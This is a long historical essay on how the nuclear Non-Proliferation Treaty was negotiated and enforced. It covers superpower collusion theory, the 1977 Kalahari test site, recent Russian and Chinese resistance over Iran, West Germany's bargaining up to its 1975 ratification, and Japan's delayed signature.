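By 1988 the United States no longer had an alliance with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, though Taiwan still bought American weapons. The Americans got the reactor closed by threatening to stop supplying the heavy water the reactor needed to run. President Lee Teng-hui, who had taken office that January, also had to sign a new promise not to pursue nuclear weapons, eighteen years after Taiwan had ratified the treaty.

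## Joint pressure by the United States and the Soviet Union

American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan worked partly because neither had another patron to turn to. Other states could switch patrons. Egypt took Soviet arms in the 1950s and American money in the 1970s, and other governments might also have changed sides if Washington or Moscow had pressed them too hard over nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that this seldom happened because the superpowers came to an understanding, mostly in private, that neither would support the nuclear ambitions of the other's clients or its own.

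### How collusion could hold

The theory combines the grand bargain with the idea of a superpower cartel. The two superpowers choose whether to coerce states that try to build nuclear weapons, and all other states choose whether to build them. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and they abstain willingly as long as they expect others to. A few want the bomb whatever anyone else does. If nobody stops those few, the willing states lose their reason to abstain, and the superpowers have more states to coerce.

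Coercion is worthwhile for the superpowers only if most states comply willingly, as in this invented example. Suppose a world with few nuclear powers is worth 20 to each superpower, and stopping one determined state means giving up 4 in trade, aid and goodwill. A superpower that stopped five such states alone would give up 20 and only break even, while two that shared the losses equally would each give up 10 and come out 10 ahead. With ten determined states, the two would only break even. With fifteen, each would give up 30 for something worth 20, so neither would try.

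Collusion also protects each superpower from the other. A superpower that coerces a client angers it, and its rival can then win the client over by offering protection or just by looking the other way. Suppose each superpower's yearly result depends on both their choices like this:

| | Rival presses would-be nuclear states | Rival shelters them |
|---|---|---|
| **Superpower presses them** | 3 | −1 |
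| **Superpower shelters them** | 5 | 0 |

In any single year, each superpower does better by sheltering, whatever its rival does, so both get 0 when they could have had 3. But they face each other year after year, and each can stop pressing once the other cheats. A superpower that cheats then gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while both get 3 every year if they keep to the deal. With these payoffs, the deal holds if each superpower values every year at least 40 per cent as much as the year before. If cheating stays hidden for an extra year, the cheat gets 5 twice and the threshold rises to about 63 per cent, so collusion is easier between rivals that can watch each other.

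Each superpower also needed the other because it had little leverage over the other's clients. The United States could threaten to cut off Taiwan's heavy water but had almost nothing to withhold from North Korea, which depended on the Soviet Union. Clients also watched the nuclear activities of their enemies in the opposing bloc, as North Korea would have watched a South Korean reprocessing plant.

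According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but well into the 1960s each still saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Moscow promised China a sample bomb in 1957 and withdrew the offer two years later. Washington shared weapon designs with Britain from 1958 and stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. France and China then proved to be difficult allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China was already quarrelling openly with Moscow when it tested one in 1964. Coe and Vaynman think these experiences persuaded both superpowers that it was worth making sacrifices to stop the next country from getting the bomb.

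### Writing the treaty together

Gibbons (2021) notes that Ireland and other states had been calling for a treaty since the 1950s, but the superpowers began drafting one only in the mid-1960s. The main obstacle was NATO's planned multinational missile fleet. The Soviet Union objected to it, and the Johnson administration was reluctant to drop it because it was meant to satisfy West Germany.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled this in the second half of 1966, according to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020). The Americans quietly dropped the plan for the fleet. In return, the Soviets accepted a permanent West German seat in a NATO group that consults on nuclear planning. They also stopped asking for wording that would ban NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to deliver American-controlled weapons in wartime. The resulting language in Articles I and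 II was loose enough for both sides to accept. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also sponsored a Security Council resolution that welcomed their promises to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty threatened with nuclear attack.

The joint drafting is good evidence that the superpowers wanted the same treaty and that each would give something up to get it. Cameron writes that allied governments in both halves of Europe feared a superpower condominium, meaning joint rule over everyone else. But joint drafting does not show that the superpowers worked together to make anyone sign.

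Coe and Vaynman test their theory partly with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and they find that the reactions support the theory. They describe the superpowers responding together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressing states to accept the treaty, and declining to help or reassure states that wanted the bomb. The last of these is hard to interpret, because a superpower that refuses to help a client build a bomb may be honouring an understanding with its rival, or may have its own reasons for not wanting the client to have one. A data set of failures also leaves out the states that joined without trouble, so it tests the theory's claims about coercion better than its claim that most states complied willingly.

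Cameron's essay gives some support to that second claim, though not because of the treaty's explicit rewards. It cites research by Dane Swango, who found only a loose link between joining and getting nuclear technology, partly because Washington did not want to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. It also cites Matthew Harries, who argues that enough non-nuclear states valued the mutual security of a treaty more than holding out for real disarmament.

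### The Kalahari test site

The best-known case of joint pressure began on 6 August 1977, when a Soviet diplomat delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to the White House. Soviet satellites had photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Brezhnev wanted American help to stop the test. American intelligence had apparently missed the site, but new photographs soon confirmed the report. Moscow also approached Britain, France and West Germany, and on 8 August its news agency, TASS, made the accusation public.

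The Western governments then applied pressure that Moscow could not, because the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and no trade worth cutting off. The foreign minister of France, which was building South Africa's first nuclear power station, warned publicly on 22 August that a test would have grave consequences. The next day President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear explosive, then or in the future. South Africa denied that the site was for nuclear tests, but abandoned it.

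South Africa did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Its engineers had planned to rehearse with a device that lacked a bomb-grade core and carry out a real test later. The pressure stopped both the rehearsal and the test that would have followed, but South Africa still built six devices in secret. In the review forum to which Maddux and Macdonald contributed, Hal Brands credits American pressure with helping to keep South Africa from revealing its weapons until it gave them up. Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz, whose work the forum reviews, think this was deliberate. When Washington failed to stop a friendly state from building a bomb, it asked the state not to test or announce one, because an open test might prompt others to follow.

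The episode fits the theory well because neither side could have stopped the test alone, since Moscow had the photographs but the leverage was the West's. It is also an easy case. South Africa's white government was never going to become a Soviet client, so Moscow gave up nothing by exposing it, and the exposure embarrassed the West in the eyes of African governments. In November 1977 both superpowers voted for a Security Council arms embargo that also barred help with South African nuclear weapons, but the main reason for the embargo was repression under apartheid.

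In South Asia, neither superpower consistently restrained a friend it needed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union was willing to tolerate a possible Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants.

### Soviet handling of its own side

Moscow had little trouble getting most of its European allies to join. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany all ratified between May and October 1969. The Soviet Union supplied their reactors and fuel and generally took the used fuel back, which left them without the plutonium they would have needed for a bomb. Because Moscow could restrain them so easily, their ratification is weak evidence of how much it was willing to give up for the treaty.

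Romania was less cooperative. Nicolae Ceaușescu was trying to loosen Soviet control, and his diplomats at the Geneva disarmament talks pressed for changes to the superpowers' text. In March 1968, at a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, Romania refused to endorse the draft, and the other six members issued a statement without it. Romania still signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia came seven weeks later, so it cannot explain the signature, though it may have made Romania less inclined to delay ratification. Romania ratified in February 1970, after the other five allies.

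Romania, like South Korea, did forbidden work on a small scale after joining the treaty. Scientists under Ceaușescu secretly separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1985, which Romania's new government disclosed after the 1989 revolution.

North Korea is better evidence of Soviet restraint, because Moscow long refused reactors to a client it had reason to keep.

Moscow treated India, a friend but not an ally, differently at different times. Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, shows this using Szalontai's 2011 study *The Elephant in the Room*. In 1967 and 1968 India's criticism of the draft treaty irritated Moscow, which feared that West Germany would take it up. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG," meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested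 a device in May 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany's parliament had approved the treaty three months earlier, and a nuclear India might be useful against China.

### Germany, parity and the change of policy

Nuti uses this record to dispute Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the superpowers turned against proliferation. He thinks the French and Chinese quarrels may have had some influence but were not the main cause. In his view, the Soviet Union had always worried most about West Germany, and its worsening relations with China only gave it another reason to seek calm in Europe.

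On the American side, Nuti points to the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States. While the United States was fairly safe from attack, it could accept the risk of putting missiles on allied territory and even giving allies some control over them. In 1960 a congressional committee found American control over the nuclear weapons at some European bases dangerously weak. Once any war in Europe could destroy American cities, Washington wanted firm control over every weapon on its side. Nuti therefore sees non-proliferation as partly a result of the superpowers' decision to stabilise the Cold War, not the reason for it.

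Cameron's account of the early 1960s mostly supports Nuti. Cameron traces the Berlin crises partly to Soviet anxiety about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and describes an unwritten deal accompanying the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, in which Moscow would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. But Cameron also reports that the 1966 compromise came only after new signs that India was moving towards a bomb, which suggests that Germany was not the only worry by then.

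Elisabeth Roehrlich, also writing in the forum, asks how earlier cooperation between the superpowers fits the theory. They had already worked together on founding the IAEA in 1957 and on the 1963 test ban, well before they supposedly learned their lesson from France and China.

Soviet behaviour after 1975 is harder for Nuti to explain. West Germany had ratified by then, yet Moscow reported the Kalahari site and went on refusing North Korea. Concern about Germany probably explains why Moscow wanted the treaty when it did, and a general dislike of new nuclear states, including its own allies, helps explain why it kept enforcing the treaty. The two motives are compatible, but only the general one would have led Moscow to restrain clients that had no bearing on Germany. Moscow's silence over India's test is the clearest sign that this general motive was weak when it conflicted with another interest.

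### After the Soviet collapse

Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world with two superpowers. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks what happens when there is only one, or when a rising power such as China has to decide whether to collude. She thinks it is increasingly expensive for the United States to enforce nonproliferation alone.

*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the years up to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, gives a more optimistic answer for the 1990s. It argues that the Cold War had given holdouts chances to evade superpower pressure, and that the end of Soviet power let the United States press them harder than before. In both accounts, a holdout has no other patron to turn to if the two superpowers collude or if only one exists.

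A third power could make enforcement easier or harder. In the numerical example, ten determined states impose a burden of 20 on each of two superpowers, and a third enforcer would reduce each share to about 13. But a third power is also another possible patron, and if it shelters a determined state, it can undo the work of the other two.

Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American leverage is shrinking. By one common index of the resources needed for war, China's share of world power rose from 11 to 23 per cent between 1989 and 2016, while the American share fell from 15 to 13 per cent. The United States has also largely lost its advantage as a supplier of reactors. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun after 2000, China and Russia supplied 19 and the United States supplied four. In its 2014 negotiations with Vietnam, the United States had to settle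 for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were ready to sell reactors on easier terms.

They also give two examples of how this affects rewards and threats. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea closer nuclear consultation and more visible deployments, and in return South Korea only repeated its existing promise not to build a bomb. Iran's oil sales to China were higher in 2022 than in 2017, before the United States reimposed its sanctions. Anderson and colleagues add a domestic cause, since a state has less reason to accept an American deal if the next president may abandon it.

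Petrovics (2026), in a January brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, describes how Russia and China became less willing to apply joint pressure. Both had helped to negotiate with Iran and had voted for sanctions on North Korea. Russian support began to falter after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia came to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms. China has called for easing the sanctions on North Korea since 2018. In terms of the table of payoffs, sheltering Iran and North Korea now brings Russia weapons and China cheap oil.

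The brief argues that cooperation would still serve all three powers, since American allies close to Russia and China might otherwise build their own bombs. That was a strong argument in Moscow in 1968, when the ally was West Germany. It is less clear that Russia or China now thinks a Japanese or South Korean bomb is likely enough to change policy. The brief also recommends extending New START, which expired the month after the brief appeared.

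### Iran and the Security Council

Iran shows the change most clearly. In June 2010 Russia and China voted for Security Council Resolution 1929, which tightened sanctions on Iran and set up a panel of experts to monitor them. The Council lifted those measures under the 2015 deal. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and that September Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. In September 2026 the board passed a resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, describes the two countries resisting enforcement a day after the board's vote.

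On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* records eleven votes in favour and two abstentions. Russia argued that the Council's authority over the matter had ended in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal expired. The sanctions remain in force, as i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) points out, but Russia and China do not accept them.

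Whether Russia and China or the United States broke an understanding depends on where the account begins. The United States left a deal that Russia and China had helped to negotiate while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied with it, and later bombed the country. Russia and China can therefore say that they are refusing to reward an attack. The Cold War understanding chiefly ruled out competing by helping other states to build a bomb, and refusing to punish Iran is a smaller step than that.

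Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency then argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

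On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on officials to consider leaving the treaty and to build up the "necessary" deterrent, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By 23 November members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. If Iran gave notice, it would have to explain its reasons to the Security Council. Ford recounts that after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, China kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test more than three years later.

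## West Germany from opposition to ratification in 1975

Soviet officials saw the treaty as aimed above all at West Germany. When its government in Bonn signed in November 1969, the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, said it was no exaggeration to claim that the treaty's whole future had depended on the German attitude. This case is the basis for Gerzhoy's argument that the United States restrains its client states by threatening to abandon them. The records show American pressure, but they also show that Bonn bargained for years and got a good part of what it asked for.

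### The 1954 pledge and the shared fleet

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons on its territory, in return for the restoration of the country's sovereignty. The pledge did not cover weapons made abroad with partners. Adenauer also believed that it held only while circumstances stayed the same. He told President Kennedy this and said that Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed. According to Lanoszka, American officials could not confirm in 1962 that Dulles had done so.

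Adenauer began to look for ways around the pledge in 1956, after the *New York Times* reported a plan to cut the US Army by a third. That October he told his cabinet that he wanted Euratom, the atomic energy community that six Western European states were about to found, to give West Germany the quickest route to making nuclear weapons, according to a minister's notes cited in *Bonn und die Bombe* (Küntzel 2014, first published in 1992). The defence ministers of West Germany, France and Italy then arranged to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France in June 1958. The German public learned of it only in 1989, from the memoirs of Franz Josef Strauss, Adenauer's defence minister.

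The United States responded to this interest with a plan for a shared NATO missile fleet, formally the Multilateral Force (MLF). Several allies would own the fleet jointly, and the United States would keep a veto over firing its Polaris missiles. West Germany was the only ally that really wanted it. Britain and France had their own nuclear forces to protect, and Poland and East Germany warned that the fleet would give Bonn access to the bomb. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose enthusiasm once they realised "how little they were getting for their money". President Johnson and Chancellor Ludwig Erhard had approved a timetable for the project, but in September 1964 the German ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, wrote that it had reached a critical point (Grewe 1964, *Memorandum des Botschafters Grewe, Paris (NATO)*).

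Lanoszka dates the quiet American retreat from the fleet to the following winter. In the treaty talks, however, the Americans kept defending Bonn's right to join such a fleet. According to an internal American note in the National Security Archive, they "stood foursquare" with Bonn on this until the autumn of 1966, and had discouraged Britain from proposing a draft treaty that would have outlawed the fleet. So for well over a year Washington protected an option it no longer meant to provide, and then gave it up in the bargain with Moscow.

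Miller, who largely accepts Gerzhoy's account, thinks that dropping the fleet weakened American assurances and led Bonn to show interest in nuclear weapons again. This complicates the theory, because Bonn still had the alliance and the American troops. If those did not reassure it, it is unclear what more a patron could offer.

Instead of the fleet, Bonn got a permanent seat in NATO's consultative committee, the Nuclear Planning Group. The seat gave it no weapons and no formal share in the decision to fire them, and Lanoszka counts this as a German defeat. Küntzel's account of the committee's early work suggests that the seat was worth more. In May 1969 the British and German defence ministers presented a 65-page paper proposing that the decision to use a battlefield nuclear weapon should belong to the country that owned the warhead, the country that owned the launcher and the country from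 which it would be fired. NATO adopted guidelines along these lines late that year, though the American president could still act alone if there was no time to consult.

In a 1955 NATO exercise, a simulated nuclear war killed or injured more than five million West Germans. The committee gave Bonn some say over American weapons fired from German soil, which a German bomb would not have done.

### Objections to the treaty

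In October 1967 a German diplomat, Georg von Lilienfeld, gave Under Secretary of State Eugene Rostow a list of eight problems with the draft treaty (*State Department Telegram 50379 to US Embassy Bonn, 'NPT'*, 1967, Wilson Center Digital Archive). West Germany had hoped that non-aligned delegations would propose its amendments, according to *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a memorandum by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When that did not work, it asked the United States to take them up more actively.

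One complaint was that the treaty was discriminatory. Conservative politicians called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension" and worse than the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026) reports that Strauss feared the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". The National Security Archive records a more measured version of the argument from Heinrich Knappstein, the German ambassador in Washington. He said the West would only be limiting itself, because the Russians would not hand out nuclear weapons anyway and the Chinese would not take part.

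Inspections worried both the government and the nuclear industry, which was among the most advanced in the world. IAEA inspectors could include Soviet citizens, who might pass on commercial secrets. Euratom, which employed only Western Europeans, already inspected West German plants, and Bonn wanted to keep that arrangement. Fear of espionage may not have been the whole reason. The *Economist* reported in March 1967 that some European officials worried far more that unequal inspections would rule out a united Europe with its own nuclear force.

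The superpowers' draft also had no time limit, and Bonn did not want to give up the weapons option forever while its protection depended on decisions in Washington. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, discussed this with Secretary of State Dean Rusk in April 1967. Brandt added that de Gaulle expected Bonn to sign but would advise against it if asked, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967). In January 1968 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger told his defence council that the treaty's inflexibility was a real long-term danger to West German security, and that West Germany might be among the first to sign a more flexible one.

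Bonn's remaining fears concerned the Soviet Union. Moscow claimed a right to intervene in West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which exempt measures against Second World War enemy states from some of the Charter's limits on force. West German officials expected Moscow to use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as another pretext to interfere, by accusing them of violations or disrupting their fuel supply. They also feared that a treaty open to every state would help East Germany win diplomatic recognition.

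The draft barred the nuclear powers from transferring control over nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly", and the word "indirectly" worried the Germans. They pointed out that since the draft already banned any transfer to an alliance, Moscow could argue that "indirectly" must refer to consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group. According to an American record in the National Security Archive, Rusk thought that the Soviet Union would probably not object to consultation, but the Germans could not see how to prove that from the text.

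### What Bonn obtained

Küntzel concludes that no other non-nuclear government influenced the treaty's wording as much as West Germany's. The main results were these:

| Subject | What Bonn obtained | What it did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Article III lets states make a joint agreement with the IAEA, so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group | Exemption from IAEA checks |
| Duration | The initial term of 25 years | An easier right to withdraw |
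| A future European force | An American statement that a federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it | The same right for a group of separate states |
| Nuclear planning | American assurances that consultation in NATO could continue | Part-ownership of any weapons |

The statement on a European force was an American interpretation and not part of the treaty. Moscow neither endorsed nor contradicted it.

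These concessions fit poorly with the view that the decisive offers to states like West Germany were made outside the treaty. Bonn got some of its demands written into the text, so every other member got the same terms. It is less clear whether the concessions persuaded anyone, because most of them were in place when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and Kiesinger's government still did not sign.

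### Rostow's warning to Barzel

Gerzhoy's key evidence is a conversation in Washington in February 1968. Rainer Barzel, who led the conservative parties in the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), was visiting as Kiesinger's envoy and met Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser and Eugene Rostow's brother. Rostow told him that Germany had to depend on collective security. If it refused to sign and chose to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, he said, it would tear the alliance apart and "face a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy reads this as a threat of abandonment and argues that West German leaders could not withstand the pressure to sign that followed.

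Rostow's warning applied to a government that both refused to sign and built a bomb. In that sentence, at least, he did not say what would happen to one that only refused to sign. He also predicted the end of the alliance without saying that the United States would end it, but such a prediction from a protector's adviser is hard to tell from a threat.

Lanoszka first replies that Bonn had already decided against a bomb of its own, so the warning applied to something it did not plan to do. This is a good answer to the claim that the warning led Bonn to sign, but it does not explain why Bonn had decided against a bomb. Gerzhoy could say that earlier American pressure was the reason.

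Barzel's written report to Kiesinger left out the warning and described how he had presented Bonn's demands. He might have passed the warning on in conversation, but his later conduct suggests that it had not frightened him. Küntzel shows that Barzel was still leading the opposition to the treaty a year later. In January 1969 he publicly repeated his rejection of it, and in February he wrote to Kiesinger, Strauss and other conservative leaders that he would not support signing it even if ratification were left to the next parliament.

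Kiesinger himself never signed. Gerzhoy notes that his tone softened during 1967, from open hostility to private assurances that Bonn would not stand in the way, and attributes this to heavy American pressure. Rostow's warning cannot have caused the change because it came later. Lanoszka suggests that the hostile language had been a bargaining tactic. He also cites research by Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, who found that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Lahti's *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) argues that Washington had few ways to punish Bonn, because harsh treatment might have turned West Germans towards neutrality or renewed nationalism.

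The Americans did threaten to remove troops from West Germany, but over money. Keeping six divisions there drained dollars from the United States, and Washington wanted Bonn to make up the loss by buying American arms. In October 1963 Rusk privately told the German defence minister that the divisions would stay only if the payments continued. The next day he publicly promised that they would stay as long as they were needed. Bonn kept paying late, and in the first year of the 1964 agreement it paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. This suggests that the Germans doubted such threats, though they might have taken a threat to withdraw over nuclear weapons more seriously.

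The best evidence for Gerzhoy's argument is what German leaders told each other. In mid-1968 Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, asked in a memorandum whether West Germany could resist pressure from East and West together and go it alone "not just without, but against the allies". He thought that the country realistically lacked the weight to do so, and that straining relations with its American protector was the most serious danger. Brandt wrote that if Bonn stayed out of the treaty, nobody would be prepared to defend it. Kiesinger had admitted in 1966 that "we cannot reject" such a treaty, and in 1969 he said that in the end one could do nothing against a superpower.

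Lanoszka quotes all of this and accepts that fear of isolation limited how long Bonn could resist, but he calls the pressure diffuse and denies that specific American threats produced the signature. His account is closer to Gerzhoy's on this point than it appears, because a patron rarely has to explicitly threaten a client that already expects to lose its protection if it refuses. The lack of a recorded threat is therefore weak evidence against Gerzhoy. However, this fear does not explain the timing. Kiesinger felt in 1966 that he could not refuse, but he was still putting off the decision when he lost office in 1969.

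### Why Brandt signed

From late 1966 the conservatives (the Christian Democratic Union, CDU, and its Bavarian ally, the Christian Social Union, CSU) governed with Brandt's Social Democrats. Strauss, who led the CSU, was finance minister and had threatened to resign if the government accepted the treaty. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 hardened opposition to the treaty. In the spring of 1969 the coalition postponed its decision until after that autumn's election, and Brandt reportedly told the Western allies that this would deprive Strauss of a campaign issue.

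After the election Brandt became chancellor, in coalition with the small Free Democratic Party, and his government signed the treaty on 28 November 1969. According to Lanoszka, Brandt's main reason was Ostpolitik, a policy of improving relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He had been working on it for years, and the US State Department's Office of the Historian records a memorandum he sent the Americans in August 1964. To take the policy seriously, the Soviet bloc wanted Bonn to accept the post-war border between East Germany and Poland, stop shunning countries that recognised East Germany, and join the treaty. Signing was the step Brandt could take at once, and he opened talks with Moscow and Warsaw soon afterwards.

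The Nixon administration mostly stayed out of West Germany's decision on the treaty. One American document attributed the progress to an "absence of pressure", which had made Germans less emotional about it. This is strong evidence against American coercion as the immediate cause. But the decision still depended on a superpower, because Moscow could grant or withhold what Brandt sought through Ostpolitik. In this account, a Soviet inducement succeeded after American warnings had failed.

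Küntzel emphasizes a commercial motive to which Gerzhoy and Lanoszka give little weight. In 1967 the West German nuclear industry had seen the treaty as a threat to its business, with inspections among its main worries. From the start of 1969 it pressed for signature harder than any other domestic group, because staying out had come to look worse. Once the treaty came into force, the United States would have to stop supplying Euratom countries with nuclear fuel unless they reached an agreement with the IAEA, and France would not let Euratom open talks with the IAEA until Bonn had signed. The industry also wanted to develop uranium-enriching centrifuges with Britain and the Netherlands, which had already signed.

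Brandt attached conditions to the signature. His government signed on the assumption that NATO or an equivalent system would go on protecting West Germany, and treated a breakup of NATO as grounds for withdrawing from the treaty. It also insisted that the treaty must not obstruct European unification, and said that it would not submit the treaty for ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. Kiesinger's government had already drafted most of these conditions, so the change of chancellor affected when West Germany signed more than the conditions it set.

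### Negotiating the inspections

The inspection talks took up nearly three of the five and a half years between signature and ratification. They began in June 1970 with a committee in Vienna that drew up the model agreement for all non-nuclear members. Until then, the IAEA could demand access to all places at all times under its founding statute. German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre proposed instead to measure only the flow of nuclear material, at a few fixed "strategic points" in each plant.

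The chief German negotiator, Werner Ungerer, worked out the main compromises with his American counterpart, Myron Kratzer, partly in restaurants and at a swimming pool. The model agreement generally limited inspectors to the strategic points and, for the first time, set a maximum number of inspections. Ungerer had achieved everything in his instructions. The Soviet delegation objected strongly at first but then gave way, apparently because a harder line might have endangered German ratification. Küntzel argues that Bonn weakened inspections for everyone by winning these limits, and that Iraq's secret programme showed the consequences. He is probably right that the limits weakened inspections. The link to Iraq is less certain, because Iraq hid much of its work at undeclared sites, and more frequent visits to declared ones might not have found it.

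Euratom and the IAEA then negotiated in Brussels from November 1971 to July 1972. The Europeans insisted that Euratom would inspect and that the IAEA would only check Euratom's methods and records. The IAEA's chief negotiator, David Fischer, replied that the treaty gave the job of inspecting to the IAEA. Under the compromise, signed in April 1973, Euratom kept its own inspectors but applied the IAEA's rules. Depending on the type of plant, Euratom would carry out 20 to 50 per cent of the maximum number of inspections in the model agreement, and the IAEA could carry out 6 to 15 per cent. Most IAEA inspectors would observe their Euratom colleagues at work. The first IAEA inspectors did not arrive in West Germany until March 1977. After India's nuclear test, the IAEA obtained an equal role in inspecting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

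### The conservative split

With the inspection agreement signed, Brandt's government sent the treaty to the Bundestag, where it had a comfortable majority. The conservatives controlled the upper house, the Bundesrat, and could have blocked the treaty by rejecting the inspection agreement, but they disagreed on whether to do so. Most of the CDU would accept the treaty if Bonn reserved more room for a European nuclear force. A CDU minority wanted to approve the inspections and leave the treaty undecided, while the CSU wanted to defeat both.

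In August 1973 Alfred Seidl, a CSU politician, gave the bluntest reason for opposing the treaty. He wrote that if Western Europe did not set up a joint nuclear force within a reasonable time, any West German government would have to consider arming its own forces with nuclear weapons, and the treaty should not rule that out. Alois Mertes, who led the CDU opponents, argued that the allies might one day release West Germany from its 1954 pledge, and that it should not make the same promise to the Soviet Union. The government had decided against its own bomb, as Lanoszka claims, but a sizeable part of the opposition still wanted to keep the option.

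On 12 December 1973 the conservative group in the Bundestag voted by 63 to 57 against ratification, overruling its leader, Karl Carstens. Only about half of its members took part. In the final vote on 20 February 1974, 90 of the 201 conservatives entitled to vote opposed the treaty, including every CSU member. Carstens voted for the treaty, although he called it the classic example of an unequal treaty.

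Küntzel finds three reasons why the CDU majority accepted the treaty. Rejection would have cut off American nuclear fuel and damaged the industry. It would also have isolated the party abroad, and at home before the 1976 election. Finally, the government agreed to add a stronger reservation about a European force. In the Bundesrat, only CSU-governed Bavaria tried to delay the treaty.

The arguments that persuaded the doubters in 1974 thus had little to do with American troops. The most concrete concerned the supply of nuclear fuel. The treaty banned its members from supplying non-nuclear states without safeguards, so West Germany's nuclear industry, which had developed using American fuel, risked losing that supply if the country stayed out. West Germany deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975, together with the other non-nuclear members of Euratom.

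## Japan's six years between signature and ratification

Japan signed the treaty about ten weeks after West Germany and ratified it on 8 June 1976, thirteen months after West Germany did. The two countries had many of the same complaints. Japanese officials resented a treaty that would rank Japan, with its growing economy, below Britain and France, and they worried about its effect on the nuclear industry. But Washington pressed Japan much less, so Japan's case helps show what else could bring an American ally into the treaty.

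### Bomb studies and Okinawa

Eisaku Sato became prime minister in November 1964, the month after China's first nuclear test. In January 1965 he told President Johnson that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. In 1967 he asked Johnson to repeat his pledge to defend Japan "against any form of attack". When Johnson announced in March 1968 that he would scale back the war in Vietnam, even strongly pro-American members of the Japanese government began to talk of loosening ties with Washington.

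Around this time Sato's government commissioned secret studies of whether Japan could and should build a bomb. Four scholars wrote the best known for the cabinet's research office, in two parts, in 1968 and 1970, and the press obtained it in 1994. They concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs without much difficulty, but that doing so would isolate the country diplomatically, and that its crowded cities would leave it very vulnerable in a nuclear war. Lanoszka links the studies, and the 1969 decision to make uranium-enriching centrifuges a national priority, to fears that the Americans were leaving Asia. He also cites evidence that Sato took the advice of scholars who opposed nuclear weapons. The studies are therefore better evidence that Sato considered a bomb than that he wanted one.

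Sato certainly wanted Okinawa back. The United States had governed it since 1945 and kept nuclear weapons there. In 1967 he had told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. The opposition used these "three non-nuclear principles" to demand that Okinawa be free of nuclear weapons too, and Sato came to regret his pledge. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return the islands without the weapons, and Sato secretly agreed that the Americans could bring the weapons back in an emergency.

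Lanoszka calls Japan's signature a negotiating ploy over Okinawa. His source, Ayako Kusunoki, suggests more cautiously that Sato might have timed it to help win Okinawa's return without nuclear weapons. Since Sato signed more than two months after Nixon had agreed to this, the signature could have helped only if he had let the Americans know earlier that he would sign.

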